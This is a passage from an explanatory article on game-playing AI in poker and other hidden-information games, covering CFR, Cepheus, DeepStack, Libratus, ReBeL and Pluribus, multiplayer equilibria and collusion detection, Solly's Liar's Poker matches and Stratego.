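Both simplifications cause errors. A program must play all the hands in a bucket the same way, even where the differences matter, as in Brown and Sandholm's example of a bucket that contains both a ten-high straight and a nine-high straight. An opponent can also choose a bet size that the program hasn't prepared for, such as $150 when it has prepared only for $100 and $200. The program must then either treat the bet as one of the prepared sizes or calculate a new response during play.

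A program can also solve its simplified game almost perfectly and still have large weaknesses in the real one. The ten-bucket strategy was exploitable by only 2.2 mbb per hand within its own abstraction, but that figure applies only to opponents who group the cards the same way. The table gives more results, in mbb per hand in the full game, from Bowling and colleagues' tests of older programs.

| Program | Loss to a best response | Average loss to Cepheus |
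|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |

Hyperborean 2011 and CFR-BR used the same abstraction. Hyperborean 2011 looked for an equilibrium of the simplified game, while CFR-BR looked for the strategy with the lowest exploitability in the real game. CFR-BR ended up about a third as exploitable, although the two did about equally well against Cepheus. Hyperborean 2009 solved its game in separate fragments, which let it group hands more finely. It lost less to Cepheus than its predecessor did, but was much more exploitable.

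### Solving limit hold'em

Cepheus avoided these errors by solving heads-up limit hold'em without abstraction. Bowling and colleagues first merged situations that are identical except for swapped suits. This lossless step left 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets, about a thousand times as many as in any imperfect-information game solved before. Storing the strategy and regrets would normally have taken 262 terabytes, but compression reduced this to less than 11.

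They ran CFR+ on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days, which would take a single core about 900 years. Each pass through the game took about an hour, and the computation needed only 1,579 passes. The final strategy's exploitability was 0.986 mbb per hand.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because nobody could detect a flaw this small in a lifetime of play. They imagine a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. With a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, an edge of about 1 mbb per hand could still be indistinguishable from luck at 95% confidence.

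Cepheus plays the latest strategy from its training. Bowling and colleagues also computed an average of the training strategies but discarded it because it was more exploitable. Theory does not guarantee that the latest strategy will be the less exploitable one. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) cites a game with three actions per player in which the latest strategy of regret matching+, the update rule in CFR+, never converges. The evidence that Cepheus is hard to exploit comes from measuring its exploitability directly.

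Cepheus plays differently from people in some ways. As the dealer, it almost never makes the last allowed raise in the first betting round, even with a pair of aces, though some strong players do so with many hands. When it is not the dealer, it continues with a wider range of hands than most people do. After the result appeared, thousands of visitors played Cepheus online. Even the strongest fifth of the regular players, ranked using a separate set of their hands, lost an average of 87 mbb per hand.

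### In what sense does bluffing emerge?

In CFR, the programmer supplies the rules, the payoffs and the method for updating regrets. The Kuhn program needs no examples of human play and no instruction to bluff. It bets with the jack because betting has done better than checking in its running totals. It learns to bluff this way even though, as Tammelin and colleagues remark, people do not usually think of deception and bluffing as machine-like traits.

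In this sense bluffing emerges from training, but it already follows from the rules and the objective. Any method that finds an equilibrium of Kuhn poker will have the second player bluff with a jack a third of the time, a rate Kuhn calculated decades before anyone ran CFR. In full-scale poker, we can predict from theory that a strong program will bluff, but it takes a computation like the one behind Cepheus to work out which hands it should bluff with and how often.

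The first player's equilibrium bluffing rate can be anything from 0 to 1/3. In the 5,000-iteration run, the first player bluffed with 21.5% of jacks and bet 66.8% of kings, close to the three-to-one ratio that equilibrium requires. *CFR and Poker* treats 1/3 as the correct bluffing rate, but 21.5% is also compatible with equilibrium. The rate the first player reaches depends on the path that training takes.

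## How did programs beat the best players one against one?

In 2015 the best no-limit programs still lost to professionals. Claudico, built by Tuomas Sandholm's group at Carnegie Mellon University, lost its 80,000-hand match by 91 mbb per hand. Such programs relied on abstraction, which reduced the 10¹⁶⁰ decision points of heads-up no-limit hold'em to about 10¹⁴. Moravčík and colleagues think the lost detail probably explains why the programs trailed human experts. After the loss, Sandholm's group scrapped Claudico and started again, according to Communications of the ACM.

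By early 2017, two new programs, DeepStack from the University of Alberta and Libratus from Sandholm's group, had beaten professionals. Both relied on search, which means computing a better strategy for the current position during play. A program that searches can work with its exact cards and the exact bet it faces.

### Why chess-style search fails

In rock-paper-scissors with a secret first move, chess-style search can settle on always playing rock, because every move appears to be worth zero. More accurate estimates don't help. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a version that doubles the stakes whenever either player picks scissors. The equilibrium is to pick rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, each move is worth exactly zero.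 Rock, for example, loses 1 to paper and wins 2 against scissors, so it averages −0.4 + 0.4 = 0. In the ordinary game all three moves are also worth zero, but the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, so a program can't work out which mixture to play from the values alone.

The second player has a different problem. The best reply depends on what the first player probably picked, and even a nearly perfect estimate of this range can produce a terrible strategy. Suppose a program estimates that the first player picks rock 40.01% of the time, paper 39.99% and scissors 20%, which is almost exactly the equilibrium. If the program takes these figures as fact, paper gains a tiny fraction of a point on average, and always playing paper is a best reply. An opponent who foresees this can pick scissors every time and win two points a round.

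### Solving the rest of the hand safely

Many programs compute a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game, before play begins. When a hand reaches a later stage, they solve that stage again in more detail. The simplest way is to assume that both players have followed the blueprint so far, work out their ranges, and solve the rest as a separate game. Researchers call this unsafe subgame solving, because an opponent may not have followed the blueprint.

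The game Coin Toss shows the danger. The coin's owner either sells it or plays on and lets the other player guess how it landed. Brown and Sandholm start from a deliberately poor blueprint, in which the owner plays on with three quarters of the coins that land heads and half of those that land tails. The guesser picks heads half the time, picks tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which pays the owner $1. Under this blueprint, 60% of the coins that reach the guesser are heads, so unsafe solving makes the guesser always pick heads. The owner can then sell whenever the coin lands heads and play on whenever it lands tails.

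Safe subgame solving makes no assumption about how the owner has played. It adds an imaginary choice at the start of the guessing stage. The owner looks at the coin and either enters the stage or takes a fixed payment. The payment is the most the owner could have won by playing on against the guesser's old strategy, which is $0 if the coin is heads and $0.50 if it is tails. The guesser now needs a strategy that gives the owner no more than the payment in either case. Such a strategy always exists, because the guesser could keep the old one.

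If the guesser never forfeits and picks heads with probability p, playing on earns the owner 1 − 2p with heads and 2p − 1 with tails. The two conditions are

1 − 2p ≤ 0 and 2p − 1 ≤ 0.5,

so any p from 1/2 to 3/4 is safe. One method, maxmargin, picks the value that beats both payments by as much as possible, which is 5/8.

| Guesser's strategy | How often it picks heads | Owner's best average gain |
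|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 (and forfeits 1/4) | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | Always | $0.75 |
| Safe solving (maxmargin) | 5/8 | $0.375 |
| Equilibrium | 1/4 | $0 |

Safe solving improves on the blueprint here but rules out the equilibrium strategy of picking heads a quarter of the time. That strategy would let an owner with heads earn $0.50 by playing on, which is more than the payment of $0, but the owner could have sold the coin for $0.50 anyway. Brown and Sandholm therefore raise the payment by the amount the opponent gave up to reach this point, which allows the equilibrium strategy again. If the same increase could apply to several later situations, the program has to divide it among them.

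*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm's paper on Libratus, applies the same idea to a poker hand of a two and a seven of different suits, which a player should fold at once. An opponent who still holds that hand later has already made a mistake. The program can therefore let the hand become slightly more profitable for the opponent, as long as playing it remains a mistake, and defend better against hands the opponent is likely to hold.

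Brown and Sandholm compared the methods in three smaller forms of poker, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The figures are in mbb per hand.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe search | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe search | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Safe search helped in all three games. Unsafe search gave the best result in the first game, but in the second it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint.

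### DeepStack

DeepStack has no blueprint. It solves the game again every time it has to act, uses the answer for one action and then discards it. Between decisions it keeps only two lists:

- **Its own range.** After each action, DeepStack updates the probability of each hand it could hold, based on how often it would have taken that action with that hand. In the 100-chip example, a bet raises the probability of the best hand from 25% to two thirds in the same way.
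- **The opponent's values.** For each hand the opponent could hold, DeepStack stores a limit on what the opponent should be able to win with it. These limits serve as the fixed payments in the next safe solve.

DeepStack keeps one list of how likely it is to hold each possible hand and another of how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand. It doesn't store how likely the opponent is to hold each hand, since any assumption about that could be wrong. When the opponent acts, neither list changes. The program recalculates its strategy from the actual pot size, so it never needs to round an unexpected bet to a size it has prepared for.

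Early in a hand, solving to the end would take too long, so DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the current betting round and estimates the values beyond it. These estimates must depend on both players' ranges. In the 100-chip example, a worthless hand earns nothing on average, but it would win all 100 chips if the bettor had the best hand often enough that the opponent should always fold.

DeepStack makes the estimates with neural networks, programs that learn from examples. Each network takes the size of the pot, the shared cards and a pair of ranges, and produces a value for every hand that each player could hold. The Alberta team trained one network on 10 million randomly generated situations after the fourth shared card, solving each one to get the correct values. They then used this network to help solve a million situations after the third shared card, and trained a second network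 on the results. During a solve, CFR changes the ranges at every iteration, so the program has to run the network each time.

Looking only a few actions ahead cuts the problem from 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. Considering only a few bet sizes cuts it further, to about 10⁷, which one graphics card could solve in under five seconds. Moravčík and colleagues proved that exploitability stays below

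k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε is the largest error in the estimated values, T is the number of CFR iterations, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The proof assumes that the program considers every possible action, so it doesn't cover the faster version that played people.

That version played 33 professionals from 17 countries online in November and December 2016. The International Federation of Poker helped recruit them. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, and the top three among those who finished won prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. The professionals played 44,852 hands in total, and 11 of them finished. DeepStack won by 492 mbb per hand. Corrected for luck with AIVAT, its margin was 486 mbb per hand, more than 20 standard deviations above zero. Against the 11 who finished, DeepStack won by an estimated 394 mbb per hand and beat 10 of them by a statistically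 significant margin.

The result leaves little doubt that DeepStack was better than its opponents, but they were not the best in the world. They described themselves as professionals when they registered, and Brown and Sandholm object that these players did not specialise in heads-up no-limit hold'em. Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta group, conceded that Libratus had faced stronger players, according to New Equipment Digest's *AI Dominance No Bluff; Beats World's Best Poker Players*. DeepStack's winning margin, about ten times what strong professionals usually win, also suggests that many of its opponents played badly.

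### Libratus

Libratus uses a blueprint for the first two betting rounds and usually starts searching in the third. It then solves the rest of the hand to the end, so it doesn't need to estimate the value of unfinished positions. If the opponent bets an unprepared amount, Libratus solves again with that bet included. In a small test game, exploitability was 1,465 mbb per hand when the program rounded such bets to a prepared size, and 119 when it solved again.

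Search also made a large difference in the full game. Playing from its blueprint alone, Libratus lost to Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 champion program, by 8 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 15. With search, it won by 63, with a margin of error of 28.

Libratus's method is only approximately safe. Earlier methods set the fixed payments at the most the opponent could have won against the blueprint. This guarantees that search does not make the program more exploitable, but it tends to make the program too cautious. Libratus instead uses estimates of what the opponent would win against the best available strategy. If every estimate is within Δ of the true value, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than that best strategy.

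In January 2017, at a casino in Pittsburgh, Libratus played Jimmy Chou, Dong Kim, Jason Les and Daniel McAulay, four specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em. Kim and Les had already beaten Claudico. The match lasted 120,000 hands over 20 days, with a prize fund of $200,000. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and they split the other $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four.

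Libratus won by $1,766,250 in chips, or 147 mbb per hand with a big blind of $100. Brown and Sandholm put the probability of doing that well by luck at 0.0002. Libratus finished ahead of all four players, but Kim lost by only 29 mbb per hand, with an estimated standard deviation of 78, so his result alone is not evidence that the program was better.

The match was close at first. According to Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), the players reviewed the day's hands together every night, looking for weaknesses in Libratus's play. By the end of the sixth day they were within $50,000 of the lead. They then decided to reraise with every hand, using a bet size they expected to work well against the program. The plan failed, which they blamed partly on bad luck, and they never caught up. They also lacked the statistics software they normally use in online games,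 so they could not easily tell whether Libratus had changed its play, for example by folding less often.

### Overnight repairs

Libratus improved during the match by fixing gaps in its own strategy overnight. Some of the players suspected that it was adapting to them or playing a different style against each of them, but it did neither. In the first two betting rounds, it normally rounded an unexpected bet to the nearest size in its blueprint, and it could lose chips if the players found a size that it handled badly. Each night, the program looked at which first-round bet sizes the four players, taken together, had used most, and how far each was from a prepared size. It then computed responses to the most important ones and added them to the blueprint if the calculation had settled by morning. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker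 Pros*, it repaired three weaknesses a night.

The players' choices thus determined which gaps Libratus repaired first, but the new responses were approximate equilibrium play, which would work against anyone. Sandholm and Brown (2017) said in a public question-and-answer session, *Science AMA Series*, that the program ignored its opponents' statistics, their cards (even after a showdown) and the time they took to decide. The players were free to use the program's timing. As a partial exception, some of the overnight calculations assumed that the opponent would always use the new bet size, which Brown and Sandholm acknowledge could be seen as exploitation. Libratus used those responses only if the opponent chose that size most of the time.

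### Bets that surprised the professionals

People usually bet between half the pot and the whole pot. Libratus bet anything from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot. Sandholm told Engadget that many of these bets are bad play according to poker books and conventional wisdom.

The bet-size formulas show how such bets can make sense. In the model where the bettor has either the best hand or nothing, almost half of all bets of 20 times the pot should be bluffs, and the opponent should call only one time in 21. With a bet of a tenth of the pot, one bet in 12 should be a bluff, and the opponent should call ten times in 11. Real hands are less clear-cut, but a very large bet can force a difficult decision on an opponent with a medium-strength hand.

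Using many bet sizes is harder than using one, because each size needs its own mixture of strong hands and bluffs. Sandholm and Brown say that people can manage only one or two sizes, while Libratus could balance about ten. Kim likewise said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* that using so many would be far too complicated for a person to do correctly. Libratus also changed its sizes from hand to hand in the later rounds, so the players had to keep adjusting. Nautilus reports that, halfway through the match, Kim said he felt as if the program could see his cards.

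### ReBeL: learning and search together

DeepStack's networks learned from randomly generated ranges, many of which would never come up in a real game. This worked with the help of expert knowledge about which situations were likely. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues compare training on random ranges to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random. Their own program, ReBeL, instead learns from situations it reaches by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go.

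To make this possible, they treat the players' ranges as part of the position. In a simple example, each player receives one of 52 cards but can't look at it. On each turn, a player announces how often they would fold, call or raise with each possible card. A referee, who can see the cards, then picks the action using the probabilities announced for the card the player holds. Both players hear the announcements, so both can work out the same probabilities for each player's card. The position consists of these 104 probabilities and the public history of the hand, and neither player knows anything the other doesn't. If the players know each other's strategies, this game is strategically identical to the ordinary version, in which they see their own cards.

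ReBeL starts a training hand with the initial ranges and uses CFR to solve the next few actions, while a neural network estimates the values beyond them. It adds the result to the network's training examples, moves to one of the positions at the edge of the search, and repeats this until the hand ends. The training examples improve as the network's estimates do. In tests on a simplified form of hold'em, a network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful, while the self-play version came close to equilibrium.

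In a real match, ReBeL has no access to the opponent's strategy, so it can't calculate the ranges with certainty. Brown and colleagues handled this without fixed payments, which they say weaken play in practice. ReBeL stops CFR at a randomly chosen iteration and calculates as if both players were using that iteration's strategies. In the modified rock-paper-scissors game, it may always play rock after one stopping point and always play paper after another. This is safe as long as the choices average out to the equilibrium, because the opponent can't predict where the program will stop. With accurate enough estimates and enough iterations, the method provably approaches equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game.

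ReBeL beat Kim by 165 mbb per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69 after correction with AIVAT. It took less than two seconds per hand on average. This is stronger evidence of superiority over Kim than Libratus's narrow win, but it comes from a single opponent. ReBeL beat Baby Tartanian8 by only 9 mbb per hand, compared with 63 for Libratus, though a margin against one program is a poor guide to overall strength.

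ReBeL can also handle any stack size or bet size within seconds, which earlier programs generally could not. Brown and colleagues did not release the poker code, partly because this ability would make it useful for cheating online.

ReBeL's networks need a probability for every hand a player could hold, which becomes impractical in games with far more hidden information. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) avoid listing every possibility in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* by continuing to train the program's strategy network on sampled positions during play. A small temporary network determines when the opponent would take the fixed payment. In Battleship, a program using this kind of search won more than 80% of its games against an opponent that did not search.

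## What changes when more than two players compete?

DeepStack, Libratus and ReBeL all aim for an equilibrium, because an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average in a two-player zero-sum game. With three or more players that guarantee disappears, even if the gains and losses still add up to zero. A player can follow an equilibrium strategy and still lose money because of how the others play.

Finding an equilibrium is also harder. Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that nobody knew an efficient general algorithm for it, even for two players, if their interests partly coincide. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any two-player game becomes one if you add a dummy player who makes no decisions and absorbs whatever the other two gain or lose. With more than two players, the best methods guaranteed to find an equilibrium could handle only a handful of strategies per player.

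### Many equilibria and no way to choose

A game about selling lemonade shows why an equilibrium might not help even if a program could compute one. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes a version in which three players each set up a stand at one of twelve spots around an island, arranged like the hours on a clock. They choose at the same time, and customers go to the nearest stand. If the stands are all at different spots, each earns the distance to the next stand clockwise plus the distance to the next one counterclockwise. For example, stands at 3, 6 and 10 o'clock earn $8, $7 and $9. If two players share a spot, they earn $6 each and the third earns $12. If all three share a spot, each earns $8.

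When the stands are at different spots and no gap between neighbours exceeds six, nobody can gain by moving alone, so the game has many equilibria. Suppose each player aims for even spacing. Alice picks 12 o'clock and expects the others at 4 and 8. Bob picks 1 and expects the others at 5 and 9, and Candy picks 2 and expects them at 6 and 10. Each player follows a different equilibrium, and Bob ends up between two close neighbours, earning $2 while Alice and Candy earn $11 each. Choosing different equilibria can't hurt a player this way in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

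A program that trains only through self-play can't learn which equilibrium strangers will play. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) illustrates this with a majority vote among three players, in which the odd one out loses. If the program learns to vote for one option and both opponents always vote for the other, the program loses every round.

Programs can sometimes coordinate through their moves alone. In 2009 and 2010, nine teams a year entered programs in a Lemonade Stand competition, in which three players each chose a spot on an island in each of a game's 100 rounds. Two players can cooperate by standing on opposite sides of the island. The third then earns $6 wherever it stands, and the pair shares the other $18. Random play would produce this arrangement in about 23% of rounds, but it occurred in 68% of rounds in 2009 and 97% in 2010. In a preliminary test, a program that never moved had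 beaten a variety of sophisticated ones, probably because other programs could easily stand opposite it.

Two players can also trap the third. If Candy always stays at 2 o'clock, Alice and Bob can stand at 1 and 3 and leave her with $2. The programs rarely did this. A player earned less than $6 in 15% of rounds in 2009 and 2% in 2010, compared with 42% under random play.

### A bluff that moves other players' money

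The same difficulty appears in a very small poker game. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, analysed an existing three-player, four-card version of Kuhn's game. They ran a form of CFR several times from different random starting points, studied the solutions and worked out a family of equilibria.

The first player always begins by checking in these equilibria. The second player can then choose how often to bet, which affects only the other two players' winnings. The table shows each player's average result in thousandths of a chip per hand.

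| Second player's move after a check | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bets | −20.8 | −20.8 | +41.7 |
| Always bets the highest card, and bets each of the two lowest a quarter of the time | −31.3 | −20.8 | +52.1 |

In three-player Kuhn poker, the second player can bluff to move money from the first player to the third without losing any. The first player then loses 50% more and can't prevent it by switching strategy. In two-player Kuhn poker, the first player can also choose how often to bluff, but the choice doesn't change either player's average result against an equilibrium opponent.

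Combining strategies from different equilibria can hurt the second player too. In one such combination, the second player loses 0.0313 chips instead of 0.0208. Betting the two lowest cards with equal frequency avoids this, but only if the other players also use strategies from the family.

Despite these problems, CFR has worked well with three players. Szafron and colleagues point out that it found approximate equilibria in this game and produced winning programs for three-player hold'em in the annual computer competition, although theory guaranteed neither result.

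### Two players against a third

Poker players can also join forces deliberately. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, distinguish collusion from cheating. Partners who tell each other their cards are cheating, because they use information the game doesn't give them. Colluding partners make only legal moves but choose them to benefit each other. For example, one might raise whenever the other does, regardless of cards, to drive everyone else out of the hand.

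To build colluding programs, they changed the quantity that CFR tries to maximise. Instead of its own winnings u<sub>i</sub>, each program maximised

û<sub>i</sub> = u<sub>i</sub> + 0.9 u<sub>j</sub>,

where u<sub>j</sub> is the partner's winnings. In a shortened form of three-player limit hold'em, this gave the partners an average advantage of 53 mbb per hand over an ordinary CFR program. That is about as much as a strong professional usually wins, and the partners never shared their cards.

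A program wins less when it helps a player who doesn't help it in return. Mazrooei and colleagues also built programs that always favoured the player on their left or the player on their right, whoever it was. In million-hand matches among 14 programs, the stronger version of one won 3 mbb per hand and the stronger version of the other lost 11, while an ordinary program of the same skill won 32.

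Collusion is hard to police because every move is legal. Mazrooei and colleagues developed a detection method that estimates how each player's actions change everyone's expected winnings. A pair looks suspicious if each partner's actions tend to help the other while the remaining player loses. This pattern doesn't prove collusion, so the method is meant to help human investigators decide where to look first.

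Partners can gain even more if they coordinate their random choices before play. Suppose two allies and an opponent each choose heads or tails, and the allies win only if they match each other and the opponent chooses differently. If the allies flip separate coins, they match half the time and the opponent differs from them in half of those cases, so they win a quarter of the games. If they agree beforehand to follow a single coin flip, they always match and win half the games. Each ally's choices still look random, so an observer could detect the agreement only by comparing the two. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (2020) deals with how to compute such coordinated plans.

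### How Pluribus works

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm developed in 2019, plays six-player no-limit hold'em, the most common form of poker. Since an equilibrium offers no guarantee in this game, they set a practical goal of consistently beating top professionals.

First, six copies of the program played each other to produce a blueprint, using Monte Carlo CFR and no examples of human play. This took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and would have cost about $144 in rented computing at the time. Libratus needed around 15 million core hours, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). To save time, in 95% of iterations the training skipped most actions that had very poor results. This helps more with six players than with two, because good players fold most of their hands early.

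Pluribus normally follows the blueprint in the first betting round and searches in every later round. Libratus searched to the end of the hand, but that would take too long in the second round with more than three players still in. Pluribus can stop earlier, at the start of the third round or just after the second raise. In their supplement to *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm call stopping early the most important improvement and estimate that it cut the computing and memory required by a factor of at least 100,000.

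A program that stops early has to estimate what the unfinished positions are worth, and those values depend on how everyone will play afterwards. Pluribus therefore lets each remaining player, including itself, choose among four continuation strategies:

- the blueprint;
- the blueprint with a bias towards folding;
- the blueprint with a bias towards calling;
- the blueprint with a bias towards raising.

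To create a bias, Pluribus multiplies the probability of the favoured action by five and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20%, the fold-biased version folds 56% of the time, calls 33% and raises 11%.

Letting players choose among continuations discourages predictable play. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing rock no longer looks safe if the opponent can switch to a strategy that favours paper. An earlier two-player program let only the opponent choose, which made the program too cautious. Pluribus lets the searching player choose as well.

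Like DeepStack, Pluribus also keeps track of its own range, which covers the 1,326 pairs of private cards it could hold. It computes a balanced strategy across all of them before looking up what to do with its actual cards.

Pluribus's search is unsafe in the same sense as in Coin Toss, because it assumes that opponents have played as Pluribus would have in their place. To reduce the risk, it always solves from the start of the current betting round, which allows for opponents who have changed their strategy since then. Brown and Sandholm chose this approach because careful unsafe search tends to win more in practice than safe search and runs about four times as fast in six-player poker.

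### What the matches showed

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two experiments. In the first, one copy played five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million. The match lasted 10,000 hands over 12 days, and the professionals shared $50,000 according to their results. Pluribus lost chips overall, but after correction with AIVAT its result was a win of 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25.

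In the second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The professionals lost an average of 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15. To reduce the effect of luck further, Brown and Sandholm replayed each hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and compared the results. Elias lost 40 mbb per hand and Ferguson lost 25. Ferguson's result had a standard error of 20, so his loss could easily have been bad luck.

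Together, the experiments make it unlikely that Pluribus won by luck, but they give only a rough estimate of its advantage. The 95% confidence interval is about −1 to 97 mbb per hand for the first experiment and about 3 to 62 for the second. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning, and got a p-value of 0.028 for the first experiment. A two-tailed test would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The results for individual professionals are even less certain. The professional who played the most hands won 142 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 86.

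The first experiment is the better test of whether Pluribus can play well against unfamiliar opponents, although its result is less certain. In the second, the human faced five copies that had all learned the same strategy by playing each other, so their play was already suited to one another. The copies could not deliberately collude, because they had no information about who their opponents were and never adapted to them.

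Pluribus kept the same approach throughout and did not try to exploit anyone's habits. But the professionals knew which player was Pluribus and could study its play. Over 12 days, they failed to find a weakness large enough to beat it. Brown and Sandholm had asked them not to collude, so the result doesn't show how Pluribus would do against two opponents working together.

Elias told Carnegie Mellon University that Pluribus's main strength was its ability to randomise consistently, which most people can't do. Pluribus also used "donk betting" far more often than professionals did. This means calling at the end of one round and then betting first in the next, which most players consider a mistake.

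### Solly and Liar's Poker

Methods designed for two players may work in six-player hold'em partly because so many players fold. Dewey, Botyanszki and colleagues observe in *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) that most hands soon come down to two players. They built Solly, a program for a game in which everyone stays involved until the end.

Liar's Poker became popular among Wall Street traders, who played it with the serial numbers on dollar bills. Each player sees only their own digits. A bid of "four sevens" means that there are at least four sevens in all the players' hands combined. The next player must bid higher or challenge. Once everyone else has challenged, the bidder can ask for a count or raise the bid again, though not twice in a row. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and pays each opponent one unit if it isn't. Solly plays a reduced version with three digits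 per player, each between 1 and 3.

Solly is a small neural network trained on 0.5 to 2.5 billion hands of self-play. Its training algorithm, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), penalises the program for moving too far from a reference strategy, which helps keep it from cycling through the same strategies. The algorithm periodically replaces the reference with the program's latest strategy. R-NaD was designed for two-player zero-sum games, and Dewey and colleagues were surprised that it also seemed to approach an equilibrium with three players.

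To test how exploitable Solly was, researchers trained other programs to beat it. Each program played against two fixed copies of Solly. The programs won about 1 unit per round against an early version but only about 0.25 against later versions, although a better opponent might win more.

Solly also played experienced Liar's Poker players. Against one opponent, it won 48% of 100 hands in the reduced game and 55% of 100 hands in a version with five digits. Against two, it won an average of 0.17 units per hand over 100 hands, with a standard error of 0.15. These results fit the description of Solly as an elite human-level player, but they aren't evidence that it was better. The programs trained to exploit Solly won more per round than Solly won from people, so a person who studied it long enough might beat it.

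Solly bluffed more than its opponents. In the three-player games, it raised its own challenged bid in about 33% of hands, while each human did so in about 8%. It also gained from winning more often with bids. In a three-player game, a winning bid earns two units and a successful challenge earns one.

In *What I learned playing liar's poker against AI*, Aaron Brown (2026), one of Solly's opponents, found it passive, unbeatable with strong hands and weaker with moderate ones. The two-player results fit this impression. Solly won every time with three of a kind, the best hand, and did slightly worse than the humans with everything else. The pattern reversed with three players, where Solly won 71% of the time with three of a kind, compared with 78% for the humans, but did better than they did with weaker hands. These figures come from only 100 hands in each format. Brown hopes he could learn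 to exploit Solly with more practice.

Dewey and colleagues also tested two OpenAI language models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3. Solly played 1,000 one-on-one hands against each, winning 60% against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3. Both models bid according to the probabilities and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. Language models played better and used less computation when they received Solly's recommended probabilities as a guide.

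Dewey and colleagues then had Solly play against two copies of o3. One copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Both copies bid according to their own digits and treated the other players' bids as honest. The winning copy acted just before Solly and could infer the other copy's digits from that copy's bids. Dewey and colleagues call this a subtle form of collusion, similar to two people agreeing on a strategy in advance and always following it.

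Neither copy played to help the other, and most of the winner's profit came from the other copy. Together they won only 3 units per 100 rounds from Solly, too little to rule out luck, since Solly's result against two humans had a standard error of 15 units over 100 rounds. Even the gap between the two copies would need several hundred rounds to be convincing, and Dewey and colleagues describe the test as preliminary. They expect people who can adapt to beat these models easily in games with several players, because such people would quickly notice how much the bids reveal.

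## Do the methods work when far more is hidden than two cards?

DeepStack, Pluribus and ReBeL all keep track of every hand a player could hold. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 such hands, but Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of the pieces, too many for any computer to store a number for each. Gabriele Farina, who helped build the Stratego program Ataraxos, says techniques from poker "definitely could not scale in this setting" (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

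Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the four rows nearest them on a 10-by-10 board. The players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the higher rank usually wins. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag or leaving them with no legal move. Pieces that have not fought stay hidden, so a player can bluff by moving a weak piece as if it were a strong one.

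### Why self-play tends to cycle

A program that can't list the possibilities can still use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network plays against itself and shifts probability towards moves that lead to wins. In games with hidden information, its strategy often cycles instead of settling, much as play in Kuhn poker swings between too much bluffing and too little.

CFR handles these swings by averaging its strategies. Neural networks are hard to average this way, so their latest strategy has to converge on its own. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved that under a common family of learning rules, if the equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game mixes all the available actions, the strategies keep returning arbitrarily close to where they started instead of converging.

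The remedy is regularisation, a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, chooses each new strategy π to maximise

Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π<sub>t</sub>).

Here q(a) is the estimated value of action a, ρ is the reference strategy and π<sub>t</sub> is the current strategy. KL measures how much two strategies differ and is zero when they are the same. The first term favours actions that win. The second pulls the strategy towards the reference, with strength α. The third limits how far the strategy can move in one update, and a larger step size η allows a bigger move.

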